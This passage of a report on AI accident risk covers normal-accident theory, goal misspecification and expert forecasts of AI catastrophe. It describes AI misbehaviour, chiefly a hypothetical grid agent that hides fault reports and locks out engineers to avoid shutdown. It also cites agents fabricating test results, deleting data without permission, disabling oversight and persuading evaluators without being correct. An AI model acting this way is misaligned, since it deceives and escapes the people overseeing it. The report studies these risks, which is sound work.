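Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, argue that the two theories describe different periods in an organisation's life. At first, staff follow the procedures and the habits work. After years without an accident, they begin to cut corners, each group in its own way. When an emergency then requires the groups to act together, they no longer can, and the outcome looks just like one of Perrow's accidents. Sociologists call this drift the normalisation of deviance, a term from research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*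 (2026) argues that the same drift is now happening in AI development.

Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that calling an accident "inevitable" may mean very little if the system probably won't last long enough to have one. A reactor that averages one catastrophe per 10,000 years of operation will probably never have one in its 40-year life. This argument is less comforting for AI, because a company that runs 10,000 copies of an agent with the same failure rate should expect an average of one catastrophe a year.

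### Testing the theories on AI agents

AI agents easily meet Perrow's first condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even developers often cannot explain what a model does or predict how it will fail. Whether agents meet the second condition, tight coupling, depends on how people connect them. An agent is loosely coupled to the rest of the system if it has to wait for a person's approval, and tightly coupled if it acts immediately on another agent's output. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that agents that rely on one another in this way can amplify errors.

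It is therefore premature to call AI accidents "normal" in Perrow's sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone who applies his theory to a particular use of AI must explain which interactions would cause the accident. Designers also have some control over how errors spread. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes research on groups of medical agents in which errors spread most easily when all the agents drew on a shared pool, while decentralised groups absorbed them. Perrow would have expected looser coupling to help, but he would also have expected the decentralised groups to be harder to understand.

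The high-reliability habits are difficult to build into software. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) claims to do so, mainly by having several AI agents work on each task and accepting their consensus. This works better when the agents make different mistakes. Suppose three agents check a prescription, the majority decides, and each is wrong once in 100 cases. If their errors are unrelated, two or more will be wrong in only about three cases in 10,000. If they run on the same model and share all its blind spots, they will all be wrong once in 100 cases, as often as a single agent. Dietterich recommends diverse models for this reason. *The Six Sigma Agent* also concedes that people may rely too much on a highly reliable system, as in the example of the nurse who clicks "approve".

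Dietterich thinks nobody should deploy AI if the organisation using it cannot be highly reliable. His example is face recognition. In 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 wanted people but had 2,451 false alarms. A police force could cope with that if officers checked every alarm carefully before acting, but a lone officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, cannot check. Many AI agents would fail the same test, because giving everyone the right to halt operations does little good when the agent finishes in two seconds.

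Both theories may also overemphasize malfunctions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on systems safety, an engineering discipline based on the observation that many accidents happen while every part works as intended. The trading agents on the freezing night might all have followed their instructions perfectly. Systems safety engineers first identify the dangerous states a whole system could reach, such as too little power for the region's heating. They then redesign the system so that it cannot reach those states, or recovers if it does. Making the agents more accurate would not necessarily prevent the power shortage or help the system recover from it.

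### A capable system with the wrong goal

In the fourth pathway, a capable system does the wrong thing. One cause is goal misspecification, where the goal people give a system is a poor stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at answering correctly. A related fault, goal misgeneralisation, arises when a system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Unlike the dosing system, the agent could still use its skills in an unfamiliar setting, since it found its way around new levels, but it used them to pursue the wrong goal.

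Suppose, for example, that a grid company puts a very capable agent in charge of keeping the number of recorded power cuts low. The company wants a reliable supply, but the agent finds that it can lower the number by suppressing fault reports. Engineers notice and try to switch it off. A shutdown would let the number rise again, so the agent cancels their passwords and copies itself to rented computers elsewhere. Unrepaired faults build up until the network collapses in midwinter, and people die of cold because the engineers no longer control the network and cannot restart it.

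An agent could cause this kind of accident without hating humans or being conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out three conditions that do have to be met: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the setting is, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. The invented grid company gave its agent broad access and permissions in a critical setting. If the agent could only have recommended repairs, it would have done much less harm, even with the same bad goal.

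In February 2026 the report's experts thought that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for loss of control. In the laboratory, models had disabled simulated oversight when researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", but agents still lost track of long tasks. That judgement already looks dated, because OpenAI's agents carried out a break-in a few months later. However, a break-in falls far short of permanent loss of control, and even further short of the extinction that some experts consider plausible. The experts also admitted that they had little detailed modelling of how the dangerous capabilities and tendencies would develop.

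### Unreliable and unauthorised actions

An Australian survey from 2025, the AI Legislation Stress Test, treated incompetence and wrong goals as separate threats. It asked 64 experts in fields such as AI, law and national security to assess five threats to Australia. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government by the charity that ran the survey, defines an unreliable agent action as an incompetent attempt to achieve the intended goal. An example is an agent claiming to have tested a security system when it made up the results. An unauthorised agent action is a competent attempt to achieve a goal the user did not intend, as when an agent asked for market research breaks into confidential databases. The survey listed loss of control separately, meaning that a developer can no longer contain a model. The other two threats involved misuse.

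| Threat | Experts who thought at least "moderate" harm likely within five years | Experts who expected "high impact" if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% |

The experts considered the most mundane kind of accident the most likely, and loss of control less likely but far worse. More than half (54%) expected loss of control to be "catastrophic", meaning over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion of damage. As in the Delphi study, these ratings are not predictions of deaths, because economic cost alone could meet the definition. "Moderate" harm, for example, meant nine or ten deaths (Good Ancestors gives both figures), 18 casualties or A$20 million in economic cost. Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI law, which may affect how it summarises the results.

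The distinction between unreliable and unauthorised actions is useful because the remedies differ. Making an agent more competent should reduce unreliable actions, but it could make unauthorised ones more harmful, since an agent that is better at hacking can get into more databases. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. Good Ancestors cites a coding agent that deleted a company's database in July 2025 as an example of unreliability, but the agent's own account included the words "without permission", so the deletion may well have been unauthorised too.

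### Which accidents should come first?

Researchers who put loss of control first argue that it may be the only kind of accident from which people cannot recover, whether or not it is the most likely. Aviation and medicine have become safer largely because investigators study each accident and engineers change something before the next one. Even high-reliability organisations allow limited trial and error. If an AI system can resist correction, people may have no chance to learn from its first serious failure, so safeguards have to be in place before anyone has seen the danger. Williams and Yampolskiy quote an earlier statement of this view, in which failures of narrow AI are comparable to ordinary cybersecurity problems but failures of AI with human-like general abilities are "fundamentally different".

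Others regard AI as a "normal technology", a phrase associated with a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean treating AI as a technology whose harms come mainly from how people deploy it, not as a potential superintelligence. People who hold this view can accept the first three pathways but reply that engineers have dealt with faulty machines, complacent operators and cascading failures before. Engineers can limit an agent's permissions, test it, monitor it and switch it off. Sceptics of loss of control argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

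The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article that presents the Stress Test's findings, accepts part of this. It says that existing regulators have most AI risks under control, and that Australia's medical and aviation authorities are best placed to deal with AI in their own fields. Its concern is general-purpose AI, for which no regulator is responsible. This division seems fair. Aviation rules can govern an AI system installed in an aircraft, but they don't cover a general-purpose agent that gets into an airport's computers while doing a different job.

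Both camps can cite events in 2026. In tests of seven models by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, according to Scientific American. In the clearest case, an agent behaved in a possibly deceptive way towards a real software maintainer without being specifically told to. Network monitoring picked up the unusual traffic, the maintainer rejected the agent's code, and the institute found no evidence of harm. Ordinary safeguards worked, as the "normal technology" camp would expect. But the other camp worries about future systems that could defeat those safeguards, and this incident doesn't show whether anyone will build one.

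Most AI researchers worry more about other things than about AI killing many people by accident. In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan and colleagues emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. When they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 10.6% of those who answered named malicious use, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Another 9.9% named "misuse", defined in the survey as incorrect or inappropriate use, much of which could be accidental.

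Worries that resemble the four pathways were less common. Poor performance, including made-up answers, came to 4.0%, overuse to 3.3%, uncritical use to 3.0%, alignment and control to 4.0%, and existential risk to 3.4%. Systems that fail together had no category of their own. O’Donovan and colleagues see the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention it gets in the media and in policy. That is reasonable as a reading of what concerns researchers most. But the question allowed only one answer, like the one in the Rethink Priorities poll, so it cannot show that the other 97% think the risk is negligible. Only 7.6% of those invited responded, and the survey is more than two years old, so it can't show how researchers reacted to the break-ins of 2026.

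The survey compared researchers around the world with the British public, using official polling from 2023. From a list of harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about the benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public, and more than a third of the public did not think AI would have any positive impact. Among researchers who considered human-level general AI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

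## What odds do experts, forecasters and the public give?

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The public gave the lowest odds, with a median of 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

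This doesn't contradict the 2023 poll in which more than four in five American voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, because the panel members had to say how probable a disaster was, not just whether it could happen.

The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and they answer new questions every month. They gave these odds before the news of the summer's agent break-ins, so some may think differently now.

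### Likely causes and dates

Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Fewer forecasters named transport accidents or people who deliberately use AI as a weapon. Because some of these causes are deliberate, the odds of an accident alone must be lower than 62%. They are probably still substantial, since infrastructure errors were one of the two most common answers.

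Supposing that the event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives rough overall odds of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. For superforecasters, the results are 18% and 35%. These estimates assume that the forecasters were supposing an event before the end of 2050. They also combine two medians as if one expert had given both answers, which may not be true.

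The experts' figures work out to a risk of about 3% a year until 2031, 5% a year from 2032 to 2035 and 4% a year after that. The yearly risk stays surprisingly flat, given that the same forecasters expect AI to become much more capable and more widely used. They may think safety measures will roughly keep up, or they may just have given round numbers, in which case the shape of the curve means little.

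### The death of a tenth of humanity

The panel's odds of a far larger disaster are much smaller, and they depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute described a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these odds of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years:

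| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Rapid odds divided by slow odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Each column gives the odds under one scenario, so an overall forecast also depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who gives rapid progress a one in four chance, and assumes slow progress otherwise, would get an overall forecast of 4% by 2100 (a quarter of 10% plus three quarters of 2%).

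There is some evidence that the panel has underestimated the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' predictions, made in April and May, of how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The organisation METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a human expert. The record was then an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. One benchmark is not enough to establish how fast AI will improve in general, but this result is a reason to take the right-hand column more seriously.

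The gap in the table may not come from speed alone, because the experts were describing two different worlds, and the one with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition or weaker regulation. Slowing AI down would therefore not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. The institute claims only that the comparison partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress. In the experts' written comments, though, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt.

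They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow so large. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt compulsory safeguards well before a tenth of humanity had died. The panel gives even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The argument that smaller disasters would prompt safeguards is convincing for hospital software or power networks, where small failures normally come before large ones, but much weaker for loss of control, where the first failure may be too severe to recover from.

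The panel also gave odds for a catastrophe of this size from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put these at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone, which leaves 5% for other causes. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If AI's 2% with slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. So the experts seem to expect rapid AI progress to add a new danger without making the old ones, such as nuclear war, much more or less likely.

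Forecasters disagree about AI's share of the risk partly because they differ on what to blame on AI. Those who gave it a large share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial by themselves.

Small probabilities matter here because the number of deaths is so large. A 1% chance by 2050 of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, comes to at least 8 million expected deaths. A 62% chance of an event that kills exactly 50 people comes to 31. Even if the experts had overstated the chance of the larger disaster a thousandfold, it would still come to at least 8,000 expected deaths, which is why some researchers give priority to the least likely disasters. But the result depends on a probability that nobody can check against past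 events, which cannot show whether the right figure is 1% or 0.01%.

### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues got much higher numbers for a much nearer date in their Delphi study. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people behind each figure ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

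For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the scale's five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by 2030, and did this once for each of two scenarios. In the "Business as Usual" scenario, as MIT FutureTech defines it, organisations and governments take no additional precautions specific to AI. In the "Pragmatic Mitigations" scenario, they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

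Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe overall and the two most similar to the accidents in the previous section.

| Risk | Accident or misuse? | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Either | 21.5% | 12% |
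| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Neither, mainly | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | Pressure that makes accidents likelier | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | Accident | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals) | Accident | About 17% | 9% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Accident | More than 5% | Between 5% and 10% |

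The figure of about 17% for misalignment adds back the eight percentage points that the experts thought mitigations would remove. The range for lack of robustness comes from Saeri and colleagues' finding that, with mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five others stayed above 10%.

A dosing system that fails on an unfamiliar patient falls under "lack of robustness". One expert in the study thought such failures would mostly cause "substantial" harm, but could become catastrophic if fragile AI components ran critical national infrastructure or defence without a backup. Accidents from overreliance on AI, another familiar kind, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most.

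A difference in scale can explain why these rankings seem to conflict with those of the forecasting panel, whose members put infrastructure errors among the most likely causes of a harm event. An ordinary software fault could easily kill 50 people, but killing a million would take something much more widespread or much harder to stop.

Experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. On misalignment, some thought that current AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from human values built into the model. Another expert replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own task list is already pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one. Another expected AI by 2030 to complete software projects that take a person 40 to 80 hours, enough for a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Another expected many small misalignments among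 AI systems with narrow tasks, such as managing a power grid, and so gave less weight to extreme outcomes. The average of 17% combines all these views, and few of the experts may hold it themselves.

### Why the Delphi figures are so much higher

Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had produced much lower odds. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts from June to October 2022, in a four-stage process with incentives for accuracy. Saeri and colleagues quote the tournament's odds of an AI catastrophe by 2030 as 0.01% to 0.35%, which were the medians for superforecasters and experts respectively. The Delphi study's 17% for misalignment is about 50 times the experts' figure and 1,700 times the superforecasters'.

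A large part of the gap must come from the threshold, which was about 800 million deaths in the tournament and one million in the Delphi study. If disasters became three times rarer with each tenfold rise in the death toll, a rule invented here for illustration, one with 800 million deaths would be about 24 times less likely than one with a million. The difference in thresholds could then reduce the unexplained gap from fiftyfold to about twofold.

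The Delphi scale also counts catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as a total surveillance state or a worldwide breakdown of trust in information. Some of the results would make little sense if it counted only deaths. Hardly any respondents can have meant that false information spread by mistake has a 12.8% chance of killing a million people by 2030, or that the environmental effects of AI have a 12% chance of doing so even with mitigations.

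The question asked about harm over five years, so an expert could reasonably have reached the $100 billion threshold by adding up losses from many separate events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Americans reported almost $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and the panel's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and more in later years, even with slow AI progress. Five years at $25 billion a year would total $125 billion in the United States alone. AI will not cause all of these losses, but a fraud expert could easily have chosen "catastrophic" on this basis.

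The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. Saeri and colleagues point out that they recruited specialists in AI risk, who had no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers invited 826 people by email or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Many of the other participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, where concern may be highest. In earlier long-range forecasting research, specialists have often given much higher odds of extreme outcomes than superforecasters have.

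The averaging method also matters, because the tournament figures are medians while the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and a tenth puts it at 80%, the median is 2% but the mean is 9.8%. This effect could be large, since the Delphi experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes. The points system may have raised the Delphi means further, because an expert who used whole points and did not want to rule out a catastrophe had to give it at least 1%, about three times the highest tournament figure.

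Saeri and colleagues reply that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. But the platform question they cite is about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Their own threshold for deaths is a million, so the agreement is weak evidence of the odds of a disaster that deadly.

The tournament and the Delphi study covered different events, so none of this shows that the tournament is right and the Delphi study wrong. Someone could consistently believe both that AI has a 17% chance of doing $100 billion of damage by 2030 and that it has a 0.1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by then. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, makes the Delphi figures look firmer than they are. In one heading, 18 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, as if someone had measured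 it, though the sentence underneath attributes the judgement to experts.

The 24 figures should not be added together, because eighteen risks at 10% already come to 180%, and a probability cannot exceed 100%. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they were all descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure.

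The truth must lie between these, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", and competition between companies could cause a misaligned system to reach the public. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they warn against inferring from their results that it is high.

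### How the odds have changed since 2022

In the tournament, the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe on the 10% scale by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.4%. In 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe on the 10% scale at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates are no higher than the earlier experts' 12%, despite four years of major advances in AI. But the two groups are different people, and the tournament's experts included specialists in existential risk, so the comparison can't show that anyone became less worried.

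Another series of surveys covers AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The mean was about three times as high.

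AI Impacts asked a separate group of the researchers how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. This narrower question is close to the definition of an accident. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for extinction by AI from all causes, even though one cause cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts' 2022 survey had produced the same two medians, 5% and 10%. The mention of losing control may have brought a vivid story to mind. A small change of wording doubled the answer among people who knew the subject well, so it would be unwise to make much of the difference between a 5% forecast and a 10% one.

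The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Its scale compares AI to earlier technologies, with 7 standing for one as important as credit cards, 8 for electricity and 9 for agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. A bigger impact could be good or bad, so these answers don't directly measure fear. But superforecasters, who were far more sceptical than experts about AI disasters in 2022, moved closer to the experts' view of how important AI will be.

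### Hopeful experts, higher odds

Experts expect more good from AI than the public does, even though they give higher odds of a deadly event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The survey also found that 58.3% of experts expected AI to make people better at taking difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public.

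These opinions are compatible. Someone who expects AI to run hospitals, power networks and much of the transport system by 2050 can easily believe both that it will do a great deal of good and that one of those systems will kill 50 people. Cars and aircraft have done both. Someone who expects AI to remain a fairly minor technology has less reason to expect either the benefits or the deaths.

The public on this panel expects slower AI progress than the experts and superforecasters do. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, the median member of the public said 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The gap between the public's 35% and the experts' 62% may therefore come partly from disagreement about how capable AI will be, rather than about how dangerous a capable AI would be.

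Earlier surveys suggest some caution about the 35%. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, almost exactly the same share as among the forecasting panel's experts. But only 17% of the adults Pew surveyed agreed, compared with 42% of the panel's public participants. Pew also found that 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts.

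People who agree to fill in forecasting surveys about AI may be unusually favourable towards it. This seems more likely than an improvement in opinion between the two surveys, since the 2026 polls show no sign of one. If these respondents are unusually favourable, a representative sample of the public might well give odds above 35%, so it is uncertain whether the public is less alarmed than the experts about an event of this size.

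## Why do the public and experts judge the same danger differently?

The public and experts often disagree about a hazard because they mean different things by "risk". Experts usually mean the expected number of deaths. Most other people also care whether the victims chose the danger, whether anyone can control it, and whether it could kill many people at once. Psychologists found this difference in the 1970s for hazards such as nuclear power, and it explains part of the disagreement about AI. But nobody has decades of death statistics for AI, so experts have to rely on judgement too.

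### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues wanted to know why laypeople and experts assessed the same technologies so differently. Their method, the psychometric paradigm, is to have people rate many hazards on many scales and then look for patterns. In their 1978 study, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes, respondents rated 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics:

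- whether people take the risk voluntarily;
- how soon it does harm;
- how well the people exposed to it understand it;
- how well science understands it;
- how much control people have over it;
- how new it is;
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers;
- how much people dread it;
- how severe the consequences are.

People who dreaded a hazard usually also rated it as deadly, hard to control and able to kill many at once. Researchers used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to combine these related ratings into a single score, which they named dread risk. A second score, unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Researchers have also repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

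Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unknown risk. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students had each ranked it as the riskiest of the 30 items, while 15 professional risk assessors had ranked it 20th. The professionals' ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard killed in a year. The laypeople gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year of any item on the list, but still ranked it the riskiest because they thought a bad year could be a catastrophe.

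Fifteen experts is a small sample, and later research supports some parts of the theory better than others. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including AI. The nine characteristics explained 81.8% of the variation in how risky people thought the hazards were. The results supported dread as a factor, but unknown risk did not form a clear second one. In American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that lack of control and involuntary exposure sometimes formed a factor separate from dread.

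### Where people place AI

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to seven digital hazards. They surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, in April 2025. Only generative AI scored high on both dread and unknown risk, roughly as nuclear power did in the 1970s. Yet the participants rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven, and malware and the theft of identities and passwords as much riskier.

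Across the seven hazards, perceived risk rose with dread but had little to do with unfamiliarity. This makes sense for generative AI, which the researchers described as software that makes texts, images and videos. A person can find such a tool strange without expecting it to do much harm. If the pattern also holds for other kinds of AI, explaining the technology may calm people less than companies hope.

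*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, these opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI became much more common in everyday life.

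In a German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared answers from 1,100 members of the public with those from 119 academic AI experts, most of them working in Germany. Each participant rated 15 out of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so the figures below are not probabilities. "Risk" here means the risk to the respondent personally.

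| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |

The public and experts disagreed about how likely some scenarios were and how risky others were. They were far apart on whether AI would destroy humanity but fairly close on how risky that scenario was. Both groups expected self-driving cars to arrive, but only the public considered them risky. Experts saw more danger than the public did in social division and in AI that knows everything about a person.

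Across all 71 statements, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. Perceived benefit had about three times as much influence as perceived risk on the experts' overall opinion of AI, and about twice as much on the public's.

On the same scale, where −100 is the most negative score, the public's average verdict on AI destroying humanity was −43, while the experts' was −81. The gap is probably due to many people answering near the middle for every statement, a pattern that shows throughout the public's ratings, rather than to ordinary Germans minding the end of humanity less than academics do. If so, the public's −20 for likelihood may also reflect half-hearted answers more than firm belief. The experts were also mostly men, while the public sample was about half women, and women tend to see somewhat more risk in AI.

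Even so, the pattern helps explain why the public's forecasts gave lower odds than the experts' to an AI event that kills 50 people. Experts in the German study generally rated the most extreme developments as much less likely than the public did, but they rated many ordinary ones as more likely, and an accident with 50 deaths belongs with the ordinary ones.

### Small accidents as warnings

If four people died in a bus crash, most people who didn't know them would forget it within a week. Four deaths caused by the hypothetical triage software, which moved patients with blood poisoning down the queue, would probably lead to questions in parliament and frighten patients in other hospitals that use it.

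*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues, explained such differences by arguing that the harm from an accident depends partly on what people take it to mean. Journalists, campaigners, officials and neighbours pass on the news and interpret it, and their reactions have further consequences, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new regulations and distrust of similar technologies. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it led to much stricter and costlier regulation of nuclear power. Slovic used the term "signal value" for how strongly people take an accident as a sign of worse to come. It is highest when they don't understand the technology well, and then even a small accident can alarm them.

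It can be rational to react more strongly to the four deaths in the hospital than to a bus crash, because people may learn more from them. Suppose the triage software is either safe, with one deadly fault in every 1,000 years of use, or dangerous, with one every ten years, and a hospital manager thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If it kills someone in its first year, she should raise her estimate to about 92%. She would learn almost nothing new from a bus crash because she already knows how often buses crash.

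The public can also play down a risk instead of amplifying it. *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) notes that the public and the media are very likely to discuss risks that score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, while people often underestimate risks that score low on both. People may worry too little about a nurse who stops checking a dosing system, because the danger is familiar and inspires little dread.

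For AI, there is more theory than evidence. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2019 argument that experts' public statements amplify fears of existential risk, which at the time had more to do with expert discussion than with actual incidents. The agent break-ins of 2026 should have been a good example of a signal, but Americans' general opinion of AI barely changed afterwards, perhaps because a break-in that kills nobody isn't shocking enough.

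### Who gets the blame?

People's reactions to an accident also depend on whether they blame a person or a machine. To test this, Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian (*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, 2020). Each car had two drivers, one that steered and one that could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

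In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly took over, so only the second driver made a mistake. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made mistakes. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in its place.

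This suggests that the public may blame faulty software too little when a human was also at fault. A nurse who clicks "approve" on a wrong dose would probably take much of the blame, even if her hospital had given her more prescriptions than she could check. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would make the same mistake and leave car makers with too little reason to improve their software.

By contrast, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2021), Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had. The results may differ because of who made the mistake, since Awad and colleagues found leniency only when both the human and the automation had made one. Participants in all these studies were reacting to short invented stories, and people might respond differently to real victims.

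People can blame a machine less without trusting it more. According to *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, earlier studies found that people are often reluctant to let algorithms make decisions, including in medicine and finance. Someone can refuse treatment by an AI system and still hold the doctor responsible when such a system fails.

### Do warnings of catastrophe create the fear?

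Some critics think the public fears an AI catastrophe because prominent people keep predicting one. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." They wanted people to discuss the present dangers of AI instead.

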